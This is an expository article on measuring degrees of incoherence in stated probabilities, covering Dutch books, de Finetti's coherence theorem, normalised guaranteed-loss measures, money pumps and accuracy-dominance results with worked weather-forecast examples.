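# Degrees of exploitability as a measure of how rational a reasoner's beliefs are

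## Stated probabilities, bets and coherence

Exploitability is the amount that bettors of a specified kind can win from a reasoner who trades at the reasoner's own probabilities. The idea comes from an older and stricter test. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have asked whether a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. A reasoner either passes or fails this test, and almost any person, committee or computer program that gives probabilities on many connected questions fails. Exploitability is a matter of degree, so it can be used to compare two reasoners who both fail.

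Exploitability is calculated from a reasoner's stated probabilities, the numbers the reasoner gives when asked how likely events are. The mathematics is the same whether or not those numbers reflect inner beliefs.

### Probabilities as prices

Suppose a contract pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. For someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.3, a fair price is 0.3. A buyer at that price gains 0.7 with probability 0.3 and loses 0.3 with probability 0.7, so the expected gain is zero. In *On the Probability Concept*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1933) supposed that a person with such a price would take either side of the bet, at any size. At a price of 0.3, they would accept 3, 30 or 300 lire for a promise to pay 10, 100 or 1,000 if the event happens, and would just as readily buy the same promise for the same amount. This is a strong assumption, since a shopkeeper,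 for example, buys at one price and sells at a higher one, and most of what follows depends on it.

Suppose that a forecaster says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. A bettor sells the forecaster both contracts and receives 1.1. Exactly one contract will pay, so the bettor hands over 1 and keeps 0.1, without needing any opinion about the weather. If the forecaster had said 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both contracts for 0.9 and collected 1. De Finetti's example was a match that one can win, draw or lose. At prices of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, an opponent who sells all three bets takes in 110 lire and must pay out 100.

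A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at a reasoner's own stated probabilities, that loses the reasoner money however things turn out. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds little agreement about the origin of the name, which was in print by 1955. The idea goes back at least to 1926, when Frank Ramsey remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability.

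Probabilities that fail to add up to 1 are the easiest case to spot, but a bettor can also exploit forecasts that violate other logical connections between events. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for a second event that must happen whenever the first does. Suppose the first is heavy rain and the second is rain of any kind. A bettor sells the heavy-rain contract for 0.95 and buys the rain contract for 0.55, gaining 0.40 up front. If it rains heavily, the bettor pays 1 and receives 1. If it drizzles, the bettor receives 1 and pays nothing. If it stays dry, neither contract pays out, so the bettor gains at least 0.40 in every case.

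### De Finetti's theorem and the coherent set

De Finetti proved that, for finitely many events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, sets the result out as follows. A forecaster states probabilities p₁, …, pₘ for m events. Each possible world settles every event, so let vⱼ be 1 if event j happens in that world and 0 if it does not. The bettor picks a stake sⱼ for each event, positive for buying the contract and negative for selling it. The forecaster's balance is then

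s₁(p₁ − v₁) + s₂(p₂ − v₂) + … + sₘ(pₘ − vₘ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative in every possible world. The theorem is that such stakes exist if and only if no probability distribution over the possible worlds gives every event its stated probability.

For one half of the proof, suppose the distribution exists, and average the forecaster's balance over the worlds, weighting each world by its probability. The average of vⱼ is then pⱼ, so every term vanishes and the average balance is zero whatever the stakes. A balance that is negative in every world cannot average zero, so there is no Dutch book.

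The other half is easier to see as a picture. The truth values in each possible world form a list of 0s and 1s, which is a corner of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube. Predd and colleagues, crediting de Finetti, show that a forecast is coherent exactly when it lies in the convex hull of those corners, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For rain and no rain, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.5) is slightly off that line. For heavy rain and rain, the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which span a triangle covering half the square, and (0.95, 0.55) is well outside it. Two events with no logical connection allow all four corners, so any pair of probabilities is coherent.

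A forecast outside the coherent set has a nearest point inside it, and the arrow from the forecast to that point gives the stakes of a Dutch book. For (0.6, 0.5) the nearest coherent point is (0.55, 0.45), so the arrow is (−0.05, −0.05), which means selling 0.05 of each contract. This is the trade already described, at a twentieth of the size. The method works in general because the coherent set is convex, so every coherent point lies at least as far from the forecast, measured in the arrow's direction, as the nearest one does. The bettor's profit in every world is therefore at least the square of the arrow's length. Mundici's proof uses Gordan's theorem about matrices, which rests on a similar separation of convex sets.

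Sources differ on who first proved the converse half of the Dutch book theorem, that coherent prices never permit a Dutch book. Hájek and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credit Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. Mundici points to the pages of de Finetti's 1931 paper that contain both halves. The argument for coherence needs the converse because, as Hájek observes, if coherent people were also open to sure losses, the threat of a sure loss would give nobody a reason to be coherent.

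Coherence does not rule out implausible probabilities. A forecaster who says 0.99 for snow in the Sahara tomorrow and 0.01 for no snow is coherent. De Finetti accepted this and compared probability theory with logic, in which "Socrates is a tree" and "trees are snakes" validly imply "Socrates is a snake", and the speaker is responsible for the premises. Coherence does limit which probabilities someone can add to those they have already given. Someone who has said 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for wind can give "rain and wind" any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, but none outside that range. De Finetti proved that the permitted values always form an interval, provided the earlier answers are coherent.

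### Scores, calibration and regret

We can fault the Saharan forecaster only by comparing the forecasts with what happened. The usual tool is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a single event, it is the squared error, which is (1 − x)² if the forecaster said x and the event happened, and x² if it did not.

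The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their real probability. If that probability is p and the report is x, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest only at x = p. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is an improper penalty, though it may seem equally natural. Under that rule, the expected penalty is 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65, so the forecaster expects to do better by exaggerating.

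Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on ten days and it rains on seven of them, those forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones, for example by saying 50% every morning in a town where it rains on half the days.

Regret is how much worse someone did by acting on the forecasts than they would have done under a specified alternative policy, chosen in hindsight. Suppose a commuter carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and over a month their losses from getting soaked and from carrying the umbrella total 9 units. If they would have lost 6 by carrying it every day, their regret against that policy is 3.

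### Why a yes-or-no standard is of little use

Unlike scores, calibration and regret, coherence as de Finetti defined it is all-or-nothing, which makes it nearly useless for grading real reasoners.

One reason is that coherence requires knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. If coherence extends to mathematics, the claim that some very large number is prime has the same truth value in every possible world, so its only coherent probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A person who has not done the calculation and says 0.5 is therefore incoherent, and a bettor who has done it can take the winning side at half price. Yet 0.5 seems the sensible answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard that it has been proved. It would be odd to call that person less rational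 than someone who is fully confident by luck, or someone who avoids incoherence by having no opinion. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hájek concedes at the outset that the rationality at issue is an ideal for agents who already know all of logic, which human beings do not.

Even when the demand is restricted to elementary logic, it remains out of reach because checking coherence is computationally hard. Fifty basic propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a million billion, and checking coherence means determining whether some probability distribution over all these possibilities fits the stated numbers. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) showed that if any distribution fits the probabilities stated for m statements, then one fits that gives nonzero probability to at most m + 1 of the possibilities,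 so a proof of coherence can be short. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast general method for solving it would yield fast methods for all the others, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

The proof by Georgakopoulos and colleagues shows that an incoherent set of probabilities can look unremarkable. Suppose a forecaster considers a network in which some points are linked, and gives each point a 1/3 probability of being red, 1/3 of being green and 1/3 of being blue. The forecaster is also certain that no point has two colours and that no two linked points share a colour. If these probabilities are coherent, any world with a positive probability is a legal colouring of the network in three colours. If a legal colouring exists, the forecaster can swap its colours round in a cycle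 to get two more, and giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 reproduces every stated probability. The forecaster is therefore coherent exactly when the network has a three-colouring, and deciding whether it has one is a classic hard problem. Checking coherence is hard here even though each statement involves at most two basic propositions, and statements that short are easy to check for logical consistency. Georgakopoulos and colleagues did find tractable cases, for instance when the links between propositions never form a loop, but a reasoner with opinions on many subjects has no assurance that its beliefs will stay within those cases.

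The theorem does not distinguish small incoherence from large. A forecaster who gives probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.401 for no rain exceeds the correct total by only 0.001, perhaps because of rounding, but the theorem puts this forecaster in the same class as one who gives 0.9 for both. The bettor's profit alone cannot measure the difference, because doubling every stake doubles the profit, and large enough bets can make even the 0.001 error very profitable. A graded measure therefore first needs a normalisation, a rule that fixes the size of the bets.

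Most objections to the bets concern the step from a possible loss to a charge of irrationality. People can refuse to bet, and most never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit them. The value of money may not add up as the argument assumes. Hájek notes that two payouts, each too small to buy a bus ticket, may be worth a good deal together. Incoherence can also guarantee a gain, through a set of bets that Hájek calls a Czech book. If the bettor in the rain example takes the wrong side and buys both contracts, the forecaster is sure to gain 0.1. These objections count against treating Dutch books as a prediction that incoherent people will go broke. They count much less against the reading that many philosophers find in Ramsey, on which a Dutch book exposes a conflict among a person's own valuations and can also measure its size.

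But how exploitable a reasoner is depends on who takes the other side of the bet. Against a bettor who knows every theorem, an honest probability of 0.5 that the large number is prime is as bad as a blunder. Against a bettor who cannot work out whether the number is prime, it costs nothing, because that bettor cannot tell which side to take. A bettor who has watched the Saharan forecaster for a month could win steadily even though the forecaster's prices are coherent. Views on graded rationality disagree about what to measure in place of coherence, and against which bettors.

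## Measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss

The most direct graded measure uses de Finetti's bettor, who can work out every logical relation between the events but knows nothing about what will happen. A forecaster's guaranteed loss is the most that this bettor can be sure of winning per unit staked. The units can reasonably be counted in several ways, and the choice can change which of two forecasters counts as worse.

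A guaranteed loss grows with the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models can do Bayesian inference, treats a Dutch book as "a binary diagnostic" that shows only whether beliefs are incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed instead, in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, to divide the guaranteed loss by the money at risk, and most later measures derive from theirs.

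### Whose money is at risk

On a contract that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if an event occurs, the buyer can lose 0.6 and the seller 0.4. The two amounts always add up to the contract's payout, called the stake. Schervish and his colleagues treat each amount as that side's investment, as if each side had put its share into escrow beforehand.

Take again the forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, and who is sure to lose 0.1 to an opponent selling one contract of each kind. The forecaster has put up 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the loss is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091 per unit that the forecaster risks. The opponent has put up 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the gain is about 0.111 per unit that the opponent risks. The stakes total 2, so the loss is 0.05 per unit of stake. Schervish and his colleagues call the 0.091 a rate of loss and the 0.111 a rate of profit. The figure of 0.05 is the "neutral" version, since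 it counts both sides' money. (In their papers the forecaster is the "bookie" and the opponent the "gambler". Some later authors use "bookie" for the opponent.)

In each case the opponent chooses the stakes that maximize the ratio. Equal stakes are best in this example. If the opponent sold 1.1 no-rain contracts for every rain contract, the gain would be 0.15 on a wet day but 0.05 on a dry one, and only the smaller amount is guaranteed.

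When there are several bets, one can also divide by the largest of them instead of their sum. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, single out the six measures that result. For the rain forecaster they come to:

| Divisor | Summed over all the bets | Largest single bet |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's money at risk | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| Opponent's money at risk | 0.111 | 0.200 |
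| Stake | 0.050 | 0.100 |

For ordinary uncertain events, all six are zero exactly when the forecaster is coherent, so the same forecasters pass de Finetti's test under each, but those who fail may be ranked differently. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares two forecasters' answers about three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One says 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other says 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so both sets add up to 1.5. Against the first forecaster, the opponent sells all three contracts, gaining 0.5 on a risk of 1.5, a rate of profit of 1/3. Against the second, the opponent does better to leave out the third contract, which would add 0.2 to the gain but 0.8 to the risk. Selling the other two gains 0.3 on a risk of 0.7, a rate of 3/7.

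The uneven forecaster is therefore worse by the rate of profit, but the two tie by the rate of loss (1/3 each) and by total stake (1/6 each). If the even forecaster says 0.52 three times instead, which of the two is more incoherent depends on whether the guaranteed loss is divided by the forecaster's stake or the opponent's. The rate of profit against the even forecaster is then about 0.39, still below the uneven forecaster's 3/7, but the rate of loss rises to about 0.36, above the uneven forecaster's 1/3.

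Schervish and his colleagues also used the rate of profit to advise people whose beliefs are incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives a home win 0.3, a draw 0.3 and an away win 0.2, which add up to 0.8. Someone then asks for the probability of a draw if the home side fails to win, with all bets on this question cancelled if it does win. Any answer between about 0.43 and 0.71 leaves the opponent's best rate of profit unchanged. The textbook ratio, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, falls inside this range. They show that it always does when the answers add up to less than 1, so such a forecaster can use the ratio without improving the opponent's best rate of profit.

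The advice does not apply to every list of events. De Bona and Staffel, who divide the guaranteed loss by the largest stake, give essentially this example. A forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.4 to wind with rain, 0.4 to wind without rain, 0.9 to wind and 0.2 to no wind. The guaranteed loss is 0.1. Adding the textbook ratio for rain given wind, 0.4/0.9 or about 0.44, raises the loss to about 0.144. Adding 0.5 instead leaves it at 0.1, because the forecaster considers wind with rain as likely as wind without rain.

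### Guaranteed loss as a distance

When the total stake is limited, the guaranteed loss equals the smallest distance the forecaster's answers would have to move to become coherent.

With stakes sⱼ, stated probabilities pⱼ and truth values vⱼ as before, the opponent's profit in a given world is Σ sⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the m events. The stakes now have a limit: |s₁| + … + |sₘ| can be at most 1. The opponent wants the stakes whose worst world is as good as possible. Call the resulting guaranteed profit G:

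G = max over stakes of [ min over worlds of Σ sⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ) ].

The opponent's minimum profit over worlds equals the minimum over the whole coherent set. A coherent assignment c is a weighted average of worlds, so the profit against c is the same weighted average of the profits in those worlds. An average is never lower than its lowest member, so including the coherent assignments that are not worlds does not lower the minimum.

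The problem is now a game. The opponent picks stakes, an adversary who has seen them picks a coherent c, and the opponent receives Σ sⱼ(cⱼ − pⱼ). By the minimax theorem, the order of play makes no difference when the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. All of these conditions hold, so the adversary may as well move first:

G = min over coherent c of [ max over stakes of Σ sⱼ(cⱼ − pⱼ) ].

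An opponent who can see c has an easy decision, which is to put the whole stake on the event where cⱼ and pⱼ differ most, buying if cⱼ is higher and selling if it is lower. The profit is the size of that gap. The adversary therefore looks for the coherent assignment whose largest gap is as small as possible:

G = min over coherent c of [ max over j of |cⱼ − pⱼ| ].

For the rain forecaster, the coherent assignments are the pairs (t, 1 − t), which differ from the forecaster's answers by |t − 0.6| and |t − 0.5|. The larger gap is smallest at t = 0.55, where both gaps are 0.05. The nearest coherent answers are therefore 0.55 and 0.45, and the distance is the same 0.05 found earlier from the bets. For the forecaster who gave heavy rain 0.95 and rain of any kind 0.55, the nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both, at a distance of 0.20. The corresponding bets are to sell half a contract on heavy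 rain and buy half a contract on rain.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) both give this proof. Dragonevskiy credits the result to earlier work, including *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015), which connected a range of Dutch-book measures with distances.

Other limits on the stakes change only the last step. If each stake can independently be as large as 1, the opponent bets the full amount on every event and collects the sum of all the gaps. The guaranteed loss then equals the Manhattan distance to the coherent set, which adds up the changes in the individual answers. This distance is 0.1 for the rain forecaster and 0.40 for the heavy-rain forecaster. If the sum of the squared stakes is limited instead, the guaranteed loss equals the straight-line distance, which is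 about 0.07 for the rain forecaster.

When a forecaster's answers for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1, the highest rate of loss the opponent can guarantee is the percentage by which the forecaster would have to cut every answer to bring the total down to 1. For answers of 0.6 and 0.5, the cut is about 9.1%, which gives 0.545 and 0.455. Most people would repair the answers the same way, by dividing each by the total.

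Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of events and possible worlds. But the number of worlds can itself be enormous, so the hardness result of Georgakopoulos and colleagues still applies.

### The worst error or all the errors

When the total stake is limited, the guaranteed loss depends only on the worst part of a forecaster's opinions. Suppose one person assigns probability 0.6 to rain in Paris and 0.5 to no rain, but is coherent about nine other cities, while another person makes the same mistake about all ten. With a total stake of 1, the guaranteed loss is 0.05 for both people, because the opponent gains nothing by spreading the stake over ten equally good Dutch books. With a separate limit of 1 on each stake, the losses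 are 0.1 and 1.0.

The difference matters when someone is trying to become more coherent. Suppose the second person repairs their beliefs about nine of the cities but slightly worsens those about the tenth, to 0.62 and 0.5. Despite the nine repairs, the guaranteed loss rises from 0.05 to 0.06 under a limit on total stake, whereas it falls from 1.0 to 0.12 under a limit on each stake.

The philosopher Julia Staffel favours limiting each stake for this reason, and De Bona and Staffel adopt her choice. They add that under a limit on total stake, anyone who gives a tautology zero credence has the maximum score, whatever else that person believes. Staffel also prefers stakes to escrow, because escrow works badly for tautologies and contradictions. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to "it will rain or it will not", the opponent buys at 0.9 and collects 1. The forecaster could lose at most 0.1 on this contract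 and does lose 0.1, so the rate of loss is 1. The rate is also 1 for a forecaster who gives 0.999, even though that forecaster loses only 0.001 per unit of stake, compared with 0.1 for the first.

Some candidate measures don't involve bets. In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda suggested comparing incoherent people by how much of what they believe is coherent when taken by itself. This comparison ignores the size of the errors, so someone whose opinions are all very close to a probability distribution may have almost no coherent part and would rank very low. Zynda accepted this and held that closeness to coherence and the extent of the coherent part are different things, both worth studying. For grading reasoners, though, it is hard to see why an error of 0.001 should count as much as one of 0.8.

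De Bona and Finger found a related difficulty for any measure based on minimal clashes, the smallest groups of statements that are inconsistent together. They proved that three desirable requirements are incompatible: that the measure be zero only for consistent statements, that it change smoothly with the probabilities, and that it be unaffected by any statement that belongs to no minimal clash. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 for rain on Saturday, 0.6 for rain at some point in the weekend, and 0.1 for rain on Sunday only. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three are not, since the first and last imply 0.7 for the weekend. If the Saturday figure rises to 0.601, Saturday and the weekend clash on their own, by 0.001, and the Sunday answer no longer belongs to a minimal clash. A measure that excludes the Sunday answer must then drop suddenly from a sizeable value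 to almost nothing. The Manhattan distance moves only from 0.1 to 0.101, because it does not meet the third requirement.

Staffel's choice has its own drawback, since the total grows with the list of questions. Asking every question twice doubles it. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, deals with this by giving each question a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to 1, so the total becomes an average. The average still reflects errors anywhere in the list, and it makes comparisons between lists of different lengths fairer. A limit on total stake seems better for an auditor who wants to know whether any answer is badly out of line.

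### Significance tests, mathematics and changing beliefs

Schervish and colleagues wanted to apply their rates to statisticians' habits as well as to gamblers and financial markets. Their example was testing at a fixed size, which means using the same threshold, often 5%, for the chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, however much data there is.

Testing at the 5% level whatever the sample size can be incoherent, as a simple case shows. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their true mean is either 0 or 1. With a single measurement, a 5% test rejects a mean of 0 when the result exceeds 1.645, and a result at that boundary is about 3.1 times as likely if the mean is 1 as if it is 0. With 25 measurements, the test rejects when the average exceeds 0.329, and an average at that boundary is about 72 times as likely if the mean is 0 as if it is 1. The likelihood ratio at the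 boundary reflects how the tester weighs one kind of mistake against the other, so a tester with fixed opinions and fixed losses from each kind of mistake would use the same ratio every time. Someone who uses 5% for both samples is in effect offering the same trade at two very different prices, and an opponent can buy at one and sell at the other. A yes-or-no standard classes every such tester as incoherent, while a rate of incoherence also measures how much the tester can be forced to lose, which may be little for some combinations of sample sizes and a great deal for others.

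Twenty years later, in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed their rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logical and mathematical claims. They were responding to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had asked how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing. Suppose a large number is in fact prime. One person gives a probability of 0.5 to its being prime, and another, who has done part of the calculation, gives 0.9. Both are incoherent, but their guaranteed losses per unit of stake are 0.5 and 0.1, so the measure reflects the progress made by calculating. However, only someone who already knows that the number is prime can work out these losses.

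The way a forecaster plans to change beliefs can also guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 for rain on Sunday and thinks tomorrow's barometer is equally likely to read high or low. Depending on the reading, the forecaster will then say 0.3 or 0.7, which average 0.5. An opponent sells the forecaster a rain contract today for 0.6 and buys it back tomorrow at the new price. The opponent also buys from the forecaster, for 0.5, a claim that pays whatever the new price turns out to be. The forecaster receives the new price on one deal and pays it on the other, so loses 0.1 either way. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) contains a formula for the best such scheme. If D is the total variation distance between the present forecast and the average of the planned later ones (0.1 here), the opponent can take at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's starting wealth, or about 0.091.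 The loss is zero exactly when the present forecast equals the average of the later ones.

### Do the bets matter if nobody makes them?

The familiar objections to Dutch books, such as that people can refuse to bet, also apply to the graded measure. In *Coherence*, Brian Skyrms notes that incoherent odds can even be the best policy for a bookmaker who knows the customers' habits. In his deliberately absurd example, the only customer always takes the losing side of the Dutch book, so the bookmaker profits.

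A forecaster might also accept some of the bets and refuse the rest. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who has bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today, and so has good reason to refuse a fair one. He adds that if an agent cares about the net result of all her transactions, it is unclear why she should complete a set of three that she can see will cost her money. Philosophers call this the package principle objection.

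Skyrms answers by separating the question of which odds to post from what a Dutch book reveals. His bookmaker values a contract on the horse Stewball at one ounce of gold, a contract on Molly at one ounce, and a contract that pays if either wins at four ounces. Together, the two separate contracts pay the same as the combined one in every outcome. The bookmaker has therefore valued the same payoffs at both two ounces and four, depending on how they are described, even if no customer ever places a bet. Skyrms reads Ramsey as treating the cunning bettor as a "dramatic device" and the sure loss as a symptom of this inconsistency.

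Skyrms responds to the complaint that the values of payoffs may not add up by stating the payoffs in units of utility, which add by definition. He observes that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid, and that nobody takes this as a counterexample to arithmetic.

The diagnostic reading is convincing as far as it goes, and the distance form of the measure supports it. A guaranteed loss of 0.05 means that every coherent set of answers differs from the given answers by at least 0.05 on at least one question, which is a fact about the answers alone. But anyone who takes this reading cannot also treat guaranteed loss as a forecast of money lost, and has a weaker case for preferring one normalisation because it reflects how people really bet.

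Beliefs with a smaller guaranteed loss are not always better guides to action. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but assigns 0.2 to both heads and tails. His guaranteed loss is 0.3 per unit of total stake, and gradually raising both numbers to 0.5 reduces it to zero. Suppose Joshua must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and one that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Acting on his 0.2 for heads, he takes the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. Once his number for heads passes 1/3, he switches to the first, which is worth 3.8, so he makes a worse choice even though he has become less exploitable.

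Joshua could have reached coherence by raising only the number for tails, to 0.8, and his decisions would then have been as good as possible for that coin. The measure gives him no reason to prefer that route, because both routes reduce his measured incoherence to zero. Konek addresses this by judging the practical value of probabilities with proper scoring rules, which also assess their accuracy.

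The guaranteed loss also depends on which questions the forecaster is asked. A forecaster who has only given rain a probability of 0.6 has a guaranteed loss of zero, and the loss of 0.05 appears only when someone also asks about no rain. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a list can never lower the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, since the opponent can always ignore the new ones. Two forecasters can therefore be compared only on the same list, and a low guaranteed loss on a short or loosely connected list is weak evidence of coherence.

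### Money pumps

Economists have built a similar measure for choices. Suppose that apples cost 2 and loaves 1, and a shopper buys three apples and one loaf for 7, although one apple and three loaves would have cost 5. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and three loaves for 7, although the earlier basket would now cost 5. The two purchases imply opposite preferences between the baskets. An arbitrageur could buy each basket in the week when it costs 5 and sell it to the shopper in the week when it costs 7, gaining 4 in total. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define the money pump index as this gain divided by the shopper's spending, which here is 4 divided by 14, or 29%. They applied it to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated the economists' consistency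 axiom at least once, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could have produced violations of that size. Like Skyrms, Echenique and colleagues treat the arbitrageur as "a fictional character". Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, proved that the money an arbitrageur can pump equals a minimum on the consumer's side, much as guaranteed loss equals a smallest distance. Andrews points out that the money pump index, unlike guaranteed loss, can jump when the purchases change only slightly.

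## Measuring incoherence by lost accuracy

For any incoherent set of stated probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. The size of that guaranteed improvement gives another graded measure of incoherence, in units of error instead of money, which applies even to forecasters who never bet.

De Finetti proved the first version of this result, for the Brier score. As Konek notes, he thought of the penalty as something the forecaster would really pay, perhaps in lottery tickets. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used similar mathematics but treated the penalty as a measure of how far beliefs are from the truth. A needlessly high penalty is then a defect in the beliefs themselves, even if nobody acts on them. Philosophers who try to derive the rules of rational belief from accuracy in this way call their programme accuracy-first epistemology.

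### Accuracy dominance

The forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it stays dry. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.55 and 0.45, has a total of 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it stays dry, which is 0.005 lower in both cases. One forecast dominates another when its total squared error is lower in every possible world.

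The picture of the coherent set explains why such a rival always exists. The total squared error is the squared straight-line distance from the forecast to the corner for the world that comes true. Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the nearest coherent point and v any of the corners. The angle at g between the lines to f and to v must be at least a right angle. If it were smaller, one could move from g a little way towards v, stay inside the coherent set because it is convex, and get closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. Pythagoras's theorem, extended to obtuse angles, then gives

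|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².

So in every world the penalty for g is lower than the penalty for f by at least |f − g|². In the rain example the coherent set is a straight line, the angle is a right angle, and the penalty falls by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in both worlds. For the forecaster who gave heavy rain 0.95 and rain of any kind 0.55, the nearest coherent answers are 0.75 and 0.75. Their penalty is lower by 0.08 if it rains heavily or stays dry, and by 0.48 if it drizzles.

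No forecast can dominate a coherent one. Because the scoring rule is proper, someone with coherent probabilities expects the lowest penalty from reporting them. If another forecast had a lower penalty in every world, it would also have a lower expected penalty, which contradicts this.

Predd and colleagues proved that both halves hold for every continuous proper scoring rule. Write s(1, x) for the penalty for saying x when the event happens, and s(0, x) for the penalty when it does not. Their proof uses the function

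φ(x) = −x·s(1, x) − (1 − x)·s(0, x),

which is minus the penalty that someone with probability x expects. For a proper rule, φ is strictly convex, so its graph lies above each of its tangents. The height of the graph at y above the tangent drawn at x therefore works as a kind of distance from x to y, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. Adding these heights over all the events gives a divergence D(y, f) between a whole forecast f and any other point y. For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x and D is the squared distance.

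In each world, the total penalty equals D(v, f) plus an amount that does not depend on the forecast. If g is the coherent point that minimizes D(g, f), then D(v, g) ≤ D(v, f) − D(g, f), which is the Pythagorean inequality again with D in place of squared distance. The nearest coherent forecast can differ between scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the rain forecaster's nearest coherent answers are about 0.5505 and 0.4495, and they lower the penalty by about 0.010 whether or not it rains.

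### When partial repairs help

Every incoherent forecast is dominated, so dominance alone is as all-or-nothing a test as de Finetti's. A graded standard also needs a reason to prefer a little incoherence to a lot. Zynda compared coherence to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but the specification still matters because a nearly cylindrical part works better than a badly misshapen one. The comparison holds for beliefs only if getting closer to coherence also brings some benefit.

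De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, measure incoherence by D(g, f), the divergence between a forecast f and the nearest coherent forecast g. They proved that if a forecaster moves part of the way along the straight line from f to g, the new forecast is less incoherent than f and also dominates it. For example, moving halfway from 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.575 and 0.475. This reduces inaccuracy by 0.00375 whatever the weather, which is three quarters of the reduction from moving all the way to g.

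The theorem requires the total penalty to be the sum of the penalties for the separate answers, and the scoring rule to be continuous, strictly proper and convex. A rule is convex if the penalty for the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their penalties. Since g has a lower penalty than f in every world, convexity ensures that any mixture of the two also has a lower penalty than f in every world. Requiring convexity is contested, and some proper rules lack it.

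In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that moving a forecast along a single path can reduce both its guaranteed loss and its inaccuracy. Under each of the three limits on stakes from the previous section, the guaranteed loss is a distance from the forecast to the coherent set. Because that set is convex, moving the forecast some fraction of the way straight towards any coherent point reduces the distance by at least that fraction. For example, the rain forecaster who moves halfway to (0.55, 0.45) halves the guaranteed loss, from 0.05 to 0.025 per unit of total stake. Almost any straight path into the coherent set reduces the guaranteed loss, but few such paths are sure to improve accuracy.

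The rain forecaster could keep 0.6 for rain and lower the probability of no rain to 0.4. This removes the incoherence, but it raises the penalty on a dry day from 0.61 to 0.72. Among coherent forecasts, only those that give rain a probability between about 0.547 and 0.552 dominate the original under the Brier score. De Bona and Staffel therefore describe the claims that less incoherence is better and that more accuracy is better as compatible, "although not equivalent".

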